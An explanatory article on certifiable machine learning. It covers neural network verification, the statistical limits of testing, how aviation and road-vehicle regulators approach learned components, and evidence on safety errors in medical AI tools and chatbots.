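# Certifiable machine learning for safety-critical uses: where proof is needed and why verification lags

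## What a certified guarantee is

Certifiable machine learning is the study of trained models whose behaviour can be proved. It is mainly used in products where a rare mistake can do serious harm, such as software that doses insulin or keeps aircraft apart. Engineers usually look for mistakes by running the model on examples and counting the wrong answers. This kind of testing works well for common mistakes but badly for one that occurs once in a million uses, because a test of ordinary size probably won't include the input that triggers it.

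A proof uses the model's internal arithmetic to show that no input within a stated range can produce a bad output, including inputs nobody thought to try. Most research on such proofs concerns neural networks and is called neural network verification. Each result is exact but narrow, so anyone who relies on it needs to know what it covers.

### A network and a property

A trained neural network is a fixed mathematical function that turns input numbers into output numbers. Training sets the weights, which are the constants inside the function. Retraining the model changes the weights and therefore the function, so any proof about the old function no longer applies to the model.

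The function works in layers. Each node multiplies the values from the previous layer by its weights, adds the products and a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through an activation function. The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, is a widely used activation function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero: ReLU(z) = max(0, z).

A property is a statement that, for every input in a given set X, the network's output lies in a given set Y. It is usually written x ∈ X ⟹ f(x) ∈ Y, where f is the network, as in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025).

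Take an invented dosing model with two inputs. One is the patient's blood glucose g, in millimoles per litre. The other is a, the units of insulin still active from earlier doses. The model has two hidden nodes and one output, the recommended dose in units:

h₁ = max(0, 10g − 20a − 39)

h₂ = max(0, 10g − 20a − 40)

dose = h₁ − 0.95 h₂

For a glucose of 10 and no active insulin, the dose is 4 units. With one unit already active it is 3. Both look sensible. Now suppose a clinician wants the model never to give insulin to a patient whose glucose is low, and writes this as a property:

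*for every g from 2 to 4 and every a from 0 to 5, dose = 0.*

Here X is a rectangle of inputs and Y contains only zero. The property is false because at g = 4 and a = 0, h₁ is 1 and h₂ is 0, so the model recommends a unit of insulin for someone on the edge of hypoglycaemia. Training put the cut-off at 3.9 instead of the 4 the clinician wanted.

If the clinician narrows the range to g from 2 to 3.9, the property becomes true, because 10g is then at most 39 and −20a is at most 0. Neither sum inside the brackets can exceed zero, so both nodes output zero and the dose is zero. This proof covers infinitely many patients and does not require running the model. It does not apply to a patient at 3.95 or to a glucose sensor that reads too high, and it does not show that zero is the right threshold for a particular person.

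### The answers a verifier can give

A verifier is a program that does this kind of reasoning automatically. It usually searches for an input in X whose output falls outside Y. If it shows that no such input exists, the property holds, and that result is a certificate. If it finds one, that input is a counterexample, like the patient at g = 4 above. It may also run out of time or stop without reaching either result.

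*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) labels these results UNSAT, SAT and TIMEOUT, which can mislead a newcomer. UNSAT is the good result, because it means that no input satisfies the description of a violation. A timeout is not evidence either way, and treating it as "no problem found" is a serious error.

A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved, and complete if, given enough time, it always determines whether the property holds. Soundness alone does not make a verifier useful, because one that always answered "unknown" would be sound. Many practical tools give up completeness for speed. As *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) explains, an incomplete verifier replaces the exact problem with a looser one that it can solve quickly. If the replacement is too loose, the verifier fails to prove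 a property that is true.

For certification, soundness matters far more than completeness, and the scoring of the field's annual competition reflects this. Under the rules in Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, a tool earned 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and none for a timeout, but lost 150 points for a wrong answer. When two tools disagreed, the one that claimed a violation had to supply its counterexample, and the organisers checked it by running the network on it.

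A verification method that has been proved sound may not be sound when it runs as a program. Katz and colleagues proved their method sound and complete for exact arithmetic, but their software used floating-point numbers, which computers round at every step. They measured the accumulated rounding error and corrected it when it grew too large, but acknowledged that this was not a guarantee. The competition was still dealing with the same problem nine years later. Earlier editions had accepted counterexamples that missed the specification by a small tolerance, so a proof and a counterexample for the same property could both count as correct. In 2026 the organisers required a counterexample's input to lie exactly in the permitted set. If its output missed the violation condition by no more than 0.0001, the tool kept its points, but the counterexample could not overturn another tool's proof.

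### Proof, statistical certificate, test score

Proof is the strongest of three kinds of evidence that developers offer for a model's safety, and the dosing model shows how much they differ. Its failures fill a small triangle in one corner of the clinician's original rectangle, where glucose is above 3.9 and almost no insulin is active. The triangle covers 1/4,000 of the rectangle's area.

Suppose a tester draws 1,000 patients at random from the rectangle and runs the model on each. There is about a 78 per cent chance that none of them falls in the triangle, in which case the tester reports a perfect score. That score is accurate for those 1,000 patients but does not guarantee a correct result for the next one. Testing more patients makes it less likely that the triangle is missed, but cannot rule it out. Katz and colleagues made this point about an aircraft system, judging that the 1.5 million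 simulated encounters in which earlier developers had tested it were not enough to show that a neural network version had no faulty behaviour.

The same 1,000 clean results can support a statistical certificate, which is an upper limit on a failure rate, derived from random samples and valid with a stated confidence. If the model failed on 0.3 per cent of patients or more, a clean run of that length would happen less than one time in twenty, so a statistician can state with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below 0.3 per cent. This is correct, since the true rate is 0.025 per cent, but the dangerous triangle is still there. The limit also holds only for patients drawn in the same way as the sample, and real patients are not spread evenly over a rectangle. In a clinic where many people have a glucose just under 4 and no active insulin, the model would fail much more often than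 the certified limit, even though the statistics are correct.

A proof over all inputs in the set does not depend on luck or on how patients are distributed. A verifier run on the clinician's property would return the failing corner as a counterexample. The proof does not cover inputs outside X or show that Y describes safety. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a US National Science Foundation workshop, adds that proof scales poorly to large models and often cannot handle properties that depend on meaning, because these typically have no formula. For example, "dose = 0" is a formula, but a verifier cannot check that "the advice is medically sound" until somebody finds a mathematical stand-in for it.

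### Certificates and certification

The word "certified" has two meanings that are often confused. A certificate, as used here, is a mathematical result showing that a property holds, or holds with a stated probability. Certification is a decision by a regulator or assessor to accept a product as safe enough for a stated use.

Certification and proof can each exist without the other. *Science of Safe AI* describes how healthcare developers traditionally show safety and effectiveness through clinical trials and statistical validation, and how regulators such as the US Food and Drug Administration certify on that basis. This process doesn't require a proof that covers every possible patient. A researcher can also prove a property of a network without any regulator approving the network. The property may be irrelevant, or the network may be a prototype that will never be deployed.

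Mathematical proof and certification have come closest together in aviation. Formal methods, the general name for mathematical proof about software and hardware, had a place in avionics well before neural networks did. *Formal methods and digital systems validation for airborne systems*, written to accompany a US Federal Aviation Administration handbook, discussed what to consider when a manufacturer offers such proofs in support of certification. The industry's expectations stayed modest. *Case Introduction* (2019), a set of slides from the avionics maker Collins Aerospace, answers "Maybe" to whether formal methods can satisfy certification objectives and refers readers to DO-333, the formal-methods supplement to the standard for airborne software. It answers "Some, but not all" to whether formal methods can eliminate testing.

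How to certify learned components is still under study. In *IPC Project ForMuLA*, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and Collins investigated how formal methods could serve as one part of what EASA calls learning assurance. NASA (2024) set out a collection of evidence that it considers necessary for machine-learned parts of aircraft. A proof would be one item among many in such a collection.

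### Adversarial examples and Reluplex

The method came from avionics, and the motive came from the discovery that neural networks get some inputs wrong even though they look no different from ordinary examples. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) described these inputs and offered a possible explanation: they are so improbable that a test set hardly ever contains one, yet so densely scattered that one lies close to virtually every test case. The researchers said they did not know how often such inputs occur. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gave a quick way to make them with small, deliberately worst-case changes to an input, and found that networks often answer wrongly with high confidence.

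This cast doubt on judging networks by their test scores, and it suggested a property to prove, called local robustness. A model is locally robust at a given input if no change to that input, up to a stated small size, alters the model's answer. For a medical scan, X is the set of all inputs within that distance of the scan, and Y is the set of outputs that give the same diagnosis.

Early verifiers could handle only very small networks, some with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 nodes. Reluplex, which Katz and colleagues tested on prototype networks for aircraft collision avoidance, could handle networks an order of magnitude larger. Katz and colleagues also explained why the task is hard. Each ReLU node has two modes, one for positive sums and one for negative. Once the mode of every node is fixed, the network becomes a set of linear equations, which computers solve easily. But n nodes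 allow up to 2ⁿ combinations of modes. The dosing model has at most four combinations, while a network with 300 nodes has up to 2³⁰⁰, a 91-digit number, so trying them one by one is infeasible.

### What NP-complete implies

Could a cleverer method avoid the explosion in every case? Katz and colleagues argued that this is unlikely, by showing that the problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks. Their argument starts from 3-SAT, a standard problem in logic. It consists of a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the question is whether some choice of true and false satisfies all of them together. Write true as 1 and false as 0, and one ReLU node can evaluate a clause with three terms q₁, q₂ and q₃:

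y = 1 − max(0, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃))

A clause's result is 1 if at least one of its terms is true and 0 if none is. "Not A" is 1 − A. The network adds up the results for n clauses, and the question is whether any input makes the total reach n. A program that could always answer this question about networks quickly would also solve 3-SAT quickly.

The published proof had gaps. A network's inputs are real numbers, so the construction needs extra nodes to rule out values between 0 and 1, but the nodes in the paper allow 0.5. When every input is 0.5, each clause adds up to 1.5 and counts as satisfied, regardless of the formula. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks*, fixed this gap and another, and the result still holds. They also showed that the problem is hard even with one hidden layer and a single output.

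NP is the class of problems for which anyone can check a proposed solution quickly. Finding a counterexample is in NP because checking one takes a single run of the network. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in the class. According to *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, a blog by two complexity theorists, "Either we have a fast way to solve them all", or there is no efficient way to solve any. This is the P versus NP question, still open in December 2026. Most people in the field expect that no efficient way exists, in which case no verifier can be sound, complete and fast on every network. Proving that *no* counterexample exists is just as hard, and in general there is no known short piece of evidence that an outsider could check instead of repeating the work.

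People often misread the result as proof that verification takes exponential time. Many theorists had assumed that 3-SAT takes exponential time, an assumption called the exponential time hypothesis, until an algorithm refuted it in October 2026. The algorithm is of little use to practitioners. Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) predicts that it will never beat the search methods that solvers already use.

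NP-completeness concerns the worst case, which can be very contrived, so it does not mean that the networks engineers actually build are hard to verify. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) proves, under a standard assumption of complexity theory, that adding a little random noise to the weights does not eliminate the hard cases. The paper expressly makes no claim that typical trained networks are hard to verify.

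Only some restrictions on a network's shape make it easier to verify. Sälzer and Lange showed that if the number of ReLU nodes stays below a fixed limit, verification time grows only moderately with the size of the rest of the problem. Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026) proved in *Iterated Narrow Networks* that verification is NP-complete even for networks only four nodes wide, so making a network narrow does not help. In their analysis, the difficulty comes from depth, or from the number of times a system applies the same network in a loop. If the number of loops has no limit, no algorithm can settle every case, however long it runs.

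Given their theorem, Katz and colleagues expected poor performance in the worst case, but they found that performance in practice "can be quite reasonable" because many of the ReLU nodes do not matter for a given property.

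## When testing is not enough, and what aviation and road vehicles require

### The 3/n rule

The limit of 0.3 per cent for the dosing model, after 1,000 clean patients, is one case of a rule for any test that ends without a failure. Suppose a product fails on a share p of its uses, and each use is independent of the others. The chance that n uses in a row all go well is (1 − p)ⁿ, which for small p is close to e⁻ᵖⁿ. For 95 per cent confidence, a statistician looks for the value of p at which a clean run would have only a 5 per cent chance:

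e⁻ᵖⁿ = 0.05, so pn = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3, so p ≈ 3/n.

After n trials without a failure, the 95 per cent upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n. At 99 per cent confidence, it is about 4.6/n. One failure during the test raises the 95 per cent limit to about 4.7/n, and two raise it to about 6.3/n.

The same rule gives how long a test must be to show that a target is met. Showing a rate below one in a thousand takes 3,000 trials without a failure, which is easy, but aviation targets are much lower. Regulators' guidance for large aircraft sets the permitted rate of a failure by how serious its consequences are, and DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, sorts software into levels on the same scale. The last column below is calculated with the 3/n rule.

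| Worst effect of a failure | Software level | Target rate per flight hour | Clean test hours needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | A | 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion |
| Hazardous | B | 1 in 10 million | 30 million |
| Major | C | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |
| Minor | D | about 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |

Three billion hours is about 342,000 years for one aircraft flying without a break, or 342 years for a fleet of a thousand.

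Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA drew this conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). Many engineers had hoped to reach one failure in a billion hours by running several separately written programs side by side. If two programs each fail in one hour out of 100,000, and do so independently, both fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours. Butler and Finelli argued that this calculation holds only if the failures are independent, and that checking independence takes as much testing as measuring the final rate directly.

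Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar result by a different argument in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). They argued that an observer who has seen a program run for t hours without a failure, and knows nothing else about it, should give it only an even chance of surviving another t hours. To be confident after a few thousand hours of testing that the program will run for a billion, the observer would have to be nearly convinced of it before the test began. They argued that proof leaves room for doubt too, since a proof can contain a mistake or concern the wrong specification.

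Real products also break the rule's assumptions that the trials resemble the conditions of use and that the product stays the same throughout. A developer who retrains a network has to start counting trials again. Simulation makes it quicker to accumulate hours, but the resulting limit on the failure rate applies only to the simulated conditions. Even if the simulator were accurate and all 1.5 million simulated encounters behind the aircraft collision-avoidance system had been free of failures, they would not have ruled out a rate of two failures per million encounters.

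### Miles on the road

Road deaths are common enough that the testing needed to measure safety is closer to feasible. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated the mileage required in *Driving to Safety* (2016), using the American average of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. An automated fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that it does no worse. That would take a hundred cars twelve and a half years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Estimating the fleet's actual death rate to within 20 per cent would take far longer, because it requires observing about 96 deaths. At the human rate, that means 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars.

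Fleets have since grown well beyond a hundred cars. Waymo, the largest operator of driverless taxis in the United States, reported 127 million miles without a human driver up to September 2025. Even if there had been no deaths, the 3/n rule would put the upper limit on the death rate at 2.4 per 100 million miles, more than twice the human average. The fleet has kept growing, and a company of that size could plausibly reach 275 million miles.

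The formula makes the death count look simpler than it is. In January 2025 a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo car, and a person died. Whether to count that death depends on whether we are measuring all deaths in crashes involving the cars or only deaths the cars cause. Waymo also changed its software many times over those miles, so the total combines results from different versions. Its cars drive mostly in cities with good weather, while the national average includes other roads and conditions.

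Waymo has stronger evidence on injuries. It reported about 90 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had on the same roads. Injuries are much more frequent than deaths, so it takes fewer miles to compare a system with human drivers. Kalra and Paddock calculated that 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that a system matches the human rate. Using injuries to judge the risk of death assumes that the two rates are related for a machine as they are for people. A system that avoids nearly all ordinary collisions could still have a rare, lethal fault that human drivers do not.

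### Which products need proof

Testing is enough for most software, which doesn't need such low rates. The arithmetic shows where testing stops being enough.

The severity of a failure is the first consideration because it determines the target failure rate and when the evidence is needed. A bank can learn from its customers how often a model wrongly blocks a payment, and refund them. A death from hypoglycaemia is irreversible, so an insulin pump's developer needs the evidence before the first patient uses it.

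A person who checks each output can make a higher failure rate tolerable, but only if they have enough time and information to object. A pilot can consider and decline a suggested cruising altitude, but a patient who is asleep while a pump delivers insulin cannot intervene. In a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) warned that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough" and that people may trust a system too much or too little.

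Even a low failure rate produces regular failures at high volume. A service that holds ten million conversations a day could fail ten times daily and still meet a certified limit of one failure per million conversations.

The 3/n rule assumes that future inputs resemble the tested ones, so it does not hold when an attacker searches for inputs that make the model fail. Because of adversarial examples, a model with a failure rate near zero on random inputs can have a failure rate near one under attack.

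Finally, some requirements contain the word "never". No finite test can support this, because the 3/n bound on the failure rate is above zero for every n. If the writer means "rarely", the requirement should state how rarely. Otherwise, it needs a different kind of evidence.

Some of these conditions matter more than others. Severe harm with no timely human check is a strong reason to ask for proof, and so is serious harm that an adversary can trigger at will. Either one alone is enough to make a strong case, while volume mostly strengthens an existing one. An automatic insulin dose meets several of the conditions, but a suggested cruising altitude meets hardly any, so a proof about it would be optional.

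### Why the software standard does not fit learned weights

Because no test can show a failure rate as low as one in a billion hours, regulators certify an airliner's flight control software by controlling how engineers write it, not by measuring how often it fails. DO-178C attaches no failure rate to its levels, but level A requires more checking than level D. The industry's long safety record supports the belief that this checking works.

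Two of those checks depend on people having written the code. Engineers trace each requirement to the lines that carry it out, and each line back to a requirement, to check that the code is complete and contains nothing unnecessary. They also measure structural coverage, which is how much of the code their tests have exercised, because untested code may hide unintended behaviour.

Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, engineers from Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* why neither works for a neural network. Nobody can read a weight and name the requirement it serves. Coverage fails because every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single test can score 100 per cent. In the dosing model, testing one patient with a glucose of 10 exercises both hidden nodes and every weight but reveals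 nothing about the misplaced cut-off at 3.9.

Learned functions therefore lack the usual substitute for measurement in the cases where measurement is impossible. *ML meets aerospace* (Luettig, Akhiat and Daw, 2024) applies the existing rules to a small example of its own, a network that identifies which device someone has connected to an aircraft's computer by how the device's voltage changes with current. The function belongs at level D in cabin lighting but at level A in emergency lighting. If it mistakes some other device for a lamp and sends power to it, the result could be a fire, which the paper classes as catastrophic. The design therefore surrounds the network with redundant and dissimilar parts so that no single fault is catastrophic. This is common practice in aviation, but it is open to Butler and Finelli's objection that someone has to show that the parts don't fail together.

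### Learning assurance in Europe

EASA's approach is learning assurance. Instead of tracing code, a developer has to show through planned, systematic work that it has found errors in the learning process and that the trained model meets its requirements, handles new data and withstands disturbances. The agency draws the development process as a W, which adds a second V for data, training and validation to the usual V of design and verification.

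Bezzecchi and colleagues list what this requires of developers. Developers must document where the data came from and whether the data represent the conditions of use, and they must test the model on independent data. One objective requires a measurable limit on how much performance may drop on new inputs. Another covers the move from the training computer to the aircraft, where different hardware or software could change the results. Developers must also explain the model's behaviour, in one form for engineers and another for pilots.

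According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA is exploring formal methods, alongside runtime monitors and automatically generated tests, as an acceptable way to meet its objectives. For example, a proof of local robustness could serve as evidence for the robustness objective.

Regulators have so far postponed the cases where proof is most needed. EASA said it would initially accept only models trained offline on labelled examples and, more importantly, no learned components at software level A or B. In the table above, this allows learned functions where 3,000 or 300,000 clean hours would match the target, and excludes them where tens of millions or more would be needed.

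None of this is binding law yet. Issue 02 of EASA's concept paper, published in 2024, sets out the objectives, which the agency describes as a first usable set, not definitive guidance. Until formal rules exist, EASA applies such objectives project by project through special conditions.

In November 2025 EASA published a draft rule for comment, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07. EASA presents it as the aviation response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. According to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*, it covers systems that assist people (Level 1) or team up with them (Level 2) and are built by supervised or unsupervised learning. A second proposal, planned for 2026, is meant to add this general framework to the rules for each branch of aviation. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More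 AI in the Cockpit*, reported in September that comments on the first proposal had closed in March, that EASA's replies were still outstanding, and that the second proposal had not yet been published.

Meanwhile, the technical guidance is further along than the rules. In June 2026 EASA released Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper for comment until 12 August. According to EASA (2026), the draft adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which works from explicit rules. It also covers Level 3, or advanced automation, where the human may be at a distance or absent. Level 3 removes the human check that makes many current applications tolerable, so certification has to depend more on evidence about the model itself.

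### The joint standard and the American approach

Manufacturers want a single standard accepted on both sides of the Atlantic, as DO-178C is for ordinary software. A joint committee of the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE has been writing one, ARP6983/ED-324, since 2019. In August 2025 the two bodies aimed to publish it in June 2026 (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025). The committee's EUROCAE page, *WG-114*, still lists it as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026. The companion documents with supporting information and use cases have a date of June 2027.

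The first edition will cover only levels C and D. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the committee, which includes the regulators, has not agreed on any guidance for A or B.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) thinks the draft standard concentrates on how developers build a model and includes too little about the finished model. It wants applicants to set requirements for measurable characteristics of the deployed system, such as its expected error, how much its output changes when the input changes slightly, and what it does outside its intended conditions. A verifier can address the last two directly.

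The FAA has also supported a more general framework, the Overarching Properties, which Luettig and colleagues summarise. An applicant argues that the defined behaviour is what people want (intent), that the product carries it out (correctness), and that anything extra in the product does no unacceptable harm (innocuity). A certificate is good evidence of correctness over the inputs it covers, and it can support innocuity if the certified property rules out the harmful outputs, but it provides no evidence of intent.

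The FAA learns from individual applications and leaves general rules for later. Its best-known case is a small neural network from Collins Aerospace that recommends a cruising level to the pilot and replaces a slower conventional calculation. Collins and the FAA chose it because it is rated level D and the pilot always makes the decision. They agreed on the evidence that would satisfy the airworthiness rules and recorded it in an issue paper, which the FAA uses for novel questions. The issue paper settles how to seek approval but does not approve the product.

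### Approvals so far

The forecast date for a first approval has slipped repeatedly. In *EASA Gears Up For First Level 1 AI Certification Next Year*, Dubois (2024) reported that EASA had a framework to certify a Level 1 system in 2025. In *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, Dubois wrote that a warning system for runway overruns would probably come first, followed by traffic detection.

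The Swiss company Daedalean makes the traffic detector, which uses cameras and a neural network to spot other aircraft. AIN (2025) reported in June 2025 that Daedalean was seeking level C, that the FAA and EASA had completed two of four audits, and that certification should follow by the end of the year. That October, AOPA, the American association of aircraft owners and pilots, wrote that no safety-critical AI had yet been certified in civil aviation. EASA's AI programme manager then spoke of a traffic detection system in early 2026, according to CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper*. Ryan's report from EASA's AI conference in September 2026 describes draft rules and ten finalists in an AI project competition, but mentions no certified airborne product.

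The delays are not surprising, since the regulators are writing the requirements during the audits. But they mean that, despite its experience with formal methods, aviation does not yet have a model case in which a proof about a neural network helped win approval for a product in service.

### Road vehicles

Cars with learned components, by contrast, are already on the road in large numbers. The industry relies on several international standards. ISO 26262 covers faults such as a failed sensor or a software bug. ISO 21448 covers harm from a system that works as designed but misjudges a situation, such as when a camera mistakes a white lorry for the sky. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends both to AI. A PAS, or "publicly available specification", is quicker to produce and more provisional than a full standard.

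Under ISO/PAS 8800, the manufacturer is expected to derive safety requirements for the AI component, control the data, test the result, monitor it in use, and combine the evidence into a safety case, which is an argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. UL 4600, the American standard for vehicles without a human driver, also uses a safety case. A safety case may include formal proof, but neither document requires it. The format leaves room for judgment, and a weak case can look much like a strong one to a reader who doesn't check the evidence.

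The UN rules that Europe, Japan and many other countries apply have moved in the same direction. UN Regulation 157, adopted in 2020 for cars that keep their lane without the driver's attention, says that the system must not cause any collision that is reasonably foreseeable and preventable. It is a "never" requirement, and the regulation goes some way towards making it exact. For another car that cuts in, the original text required the system to avoid a collision if the time left before impact exceeded

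v / (2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds,

where v is the closing speed in metres per second and 6 stands for a braking rate in metres per second squared. At a closing speed of 10 metres per second the threshold is about 1.2 seconds, or 12 metres of road.

The formula's terms are speeds and distances, but the car's network receives camera images, so a verifier can't check the network against the formula directly. Nobody has a formula for the set of all images in which a car is cutting in 12 metres ahead. Approval bodies therefore rely on track tests, simulation and audits. The UN text for automated driving in general, which an expert working party agreed in early 2026, also relies on a safety case, an audit of the manufacturer's safety management, and monitoring in service.

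In its 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles, the European Union went further than most by suggesting an indicative limit of one death per 10 million hours of operation. By the 3/n rule, a manufacturer would need to drive 30 million hours without a death to show that its vehicles meet that limit. The United States does not require approval before sale. Manufacturers declare that their vehicles meet the federal standards, and the regulator steps in if defects appear.

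### Whether benefits can replace proof

Regulators accept many products that nobody has proved safe. They license medicines with known fatal side effects, for example, because the medicines save more patients than they harm. By the same reasoning, demanding proof would keep useful systems out of service while people continue to die from the alternatives. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Kalra and David Groves modelled this trade-off for automated cars. In most of their scenarios, allowing the cars on the road once they were 10 per cent safer than the average driver saved more lives than waiting until they were nearly perfect. Over several decades, the difference could reach hundreds of thousands of lives.

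This argument succeeds against requiring proof everywhere, but it depends on somebody knowing the risk well enough to weigh it against the benefit. That is feasible for road vehicles. Assuming an average speed of 30 miles per hour, the American death rate is about one death in three million hours, so operators of a large fleet can find out within a few years whether it does better, and injuries give an earlier warning. The aviation target for a single catastrophic failure is about 300 times lower. Operators would learn that they had missed it only through accidents, too late for the comparison with benefits. EASA has in any case ruled out this trade-off for aircraft, stating that AI "cannot lower safety expectations".

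An adversary also upsets the calculation, because the risk measured before an attack is a poor guide to the risk after it. Average benefit is also a poor defence for a fault that the developer could have removed. An insulin model might help most patients but give insulin to some whose glucose is already low. A verifier might find that fault in seconds and retraining might fix it, with no loss to the patients the model helps.

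The difficult decisions are about models that are too large for formal proof but might still do a great deal of good. A regulator has to compare such a model with what people would use otherwise. If a conventional program already does the job to aviation's standard, replacing it with a learned model can improve safety only slightly and adds an unmeasured risk. But a well-tested model without a proof may be the better choice when the alternative is a tired driver or no treatment at all.

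## Why healthcare and regulated dialogue need guarantees

Medical AI includes pumps that inject a drug without human approval and programs that draft advice for a doctor to read. Each one's need for proof depends mainly on who could notice a mistake and whether they would do so in time.

### Automatic dosing and image triage

An automated insulin system is a closed loop. A sensor under the skin measures glucose every few minutes, a program calculates the dose, and a pump delivers it. Nobody reviews each dose, the patient may be asleep or a small child, and injected insulin keeps lowering glucose for several hours. A low-glucose alarm gives some protection by prompting the patient to eat sugar, but it relies on the same sensor as the dosing program. If the sensor reads too high, the pump gives too much insulin and the alarm stays silent.

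Closed-loop dosing is therefore the strongest medical case for proof. It is also one of the easier uses to verify, because the inputs and outputs are a few numbers with known units. Researchers have already verified an experimental dosing controller.

Image triage software moves scans with a suspected stroke or bleed to the front of a radiologist's queue. If the software misses a bleed, the scan keeps its ordinary place and the radiologist finds it minutes or hours later. That delay can be serious, but the patient is no worse off than in a hospital without the software, as long as radiologists don't start treating unflagged scans as safe.

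In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, a program that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina and decides, without a specialist, whether to refer the patient. In a trial of 900 patients, it detected about 87 per cent of those who had more than mild disease. Because no doctor reads the image, a patient it misses goes home and may wait a year for the next screening. However, a trial of ordinary size can measure a failure this common, so proof matters less here than in dosing.

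### Decision support read by a clinician

A clinician who reads a program's advice before acting usually has minutes or days to reject it. In theory, this makes advising clinicians the safest of the four uses, but recent trials suggest that clinicians do not reliably reject bad advice.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial in 16 Kenyan clinics. About half of the 103 clinical officers (practitioners with a three-year diploma) had a language model that checked their notes during the consultation and showed a red alert if it classified something as wrong or harmful. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 per cent of patients with the software and 2.0 per cent without it, and the adjusted difference was not statistically significant.

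Experts then reviewed 1,000 of the red alerts. They rated the model's advice safe or mostly safe in 92 per cent of cases and unsafe to some degree in 4 per cent. The clinicians followed the advice fully in fewer than one case in five, and the experts thought the clinicians' decision about whether to follow it was unjustified in 72 per cent. Since most of the advice was good, the clinicians' usual mistake was probably to disregard it.

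The trial also shows how little a large study can reveal about rare harm. Among nearly 4,700 patients who had the software, reviewers linked no serious adverse event to it. By the 3/n rule, the true rate could still be as high as one in 1,560. Agweyu and colleagues acknowledge they could not rule out rare harms. Detecting modest differences in deaths and hospital admissions would have required more than 100,000 patients, and they decided not to extend the trial.

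Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) measured potential harm more directly in *First, do NOHARM*. They asked specialists to rate the benefit and harm of 4,249 possible actions in 100 real cases where a doctor had written to a specialist for advice. Acting directly on a model's recommendations could have caused severe harm in 2.9 to 24.6 per cent of cases, depending on the model, compared with 37 per cent for doing nothing.

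More than 80 per cent of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to recommend a test that the patient needed. A missing suggestion is much harder for a reader to notice than a bad one. In the randomised part of the study, 101 American physicians did better with AI than without it, but they still left out many of its valuable suggestions and scored lower than many of the AI systems alone.

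### Chatbots and unsafe answers

The only person checking a chatbot's medical advice is usually the person who asked for it, and they asked because they didn't know the answer. *CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) cites a poll in which 32 per cent of American adults said they had used AI chatbots for health information in the past year.

Concern about the safety of medical dialogue systems predates modern chatbots. In 2018 Timothy Bickmore and colleagues asked 54 people to put medical questions to Siri, Alexa and Google Assistant and then say what they would do. The assistants often failed to understand the question at all. Of the tasks participants completed, 29 per cent ended in a choice that could have caused harm and 16 per cent in one that could have caused death.

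Language models understand the question far more often, but some of their answers are still dangerous. For *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025), physicians reviewed 888 answers from four chatbots and rated 5 to 13 per cent of each chatbot's answers as unsafe. Those models are now old. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested three models, including the much newer GPT-5.5, on lung and breathing problems. GPT-5.5 did best, but all three made major safety errors, particularly in acute cases.

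These studies measure what could happen if a patient followed the advice. There is less evidence of actual injury, and most of it comes from individual cases. In 2025 American doctors described a 60-year-old man who had replaced table salt with sodium bromide for three months after consulting ChatGPT. He was hospitalised with paranoia and hallucinations from bromide poisoning. The systematic review *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* found no study that reported a serious adverse event caused by the tool, although the tools rated up to 17 per cent of cases as less urgent than they were. Studies of a few hundred patients would probably miss rare injuries.

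### Missed emergencies

The most widely reported figure comes from a test of ChatGPT Health, a consumer service that OpenAI launched in January 2026. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) gave the service 60 written cases, each in 16 versions that varied details such as the patient's race or a relative's opinion. In 33 of 64 responses to emergencies (52 per cent), the service advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours when the patient needed to go to hospital at once.

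The 64 responses came from four written cases of two conditions, a worsening asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In another test, the service missed none of four textbook emergencies, including stroke and anaphylaxis, in 128 responses. The 52 per cent error rate is therefore good evidence that the service mishandles certain emergencies, but a poor estimate of how often it misses emergencies in general.

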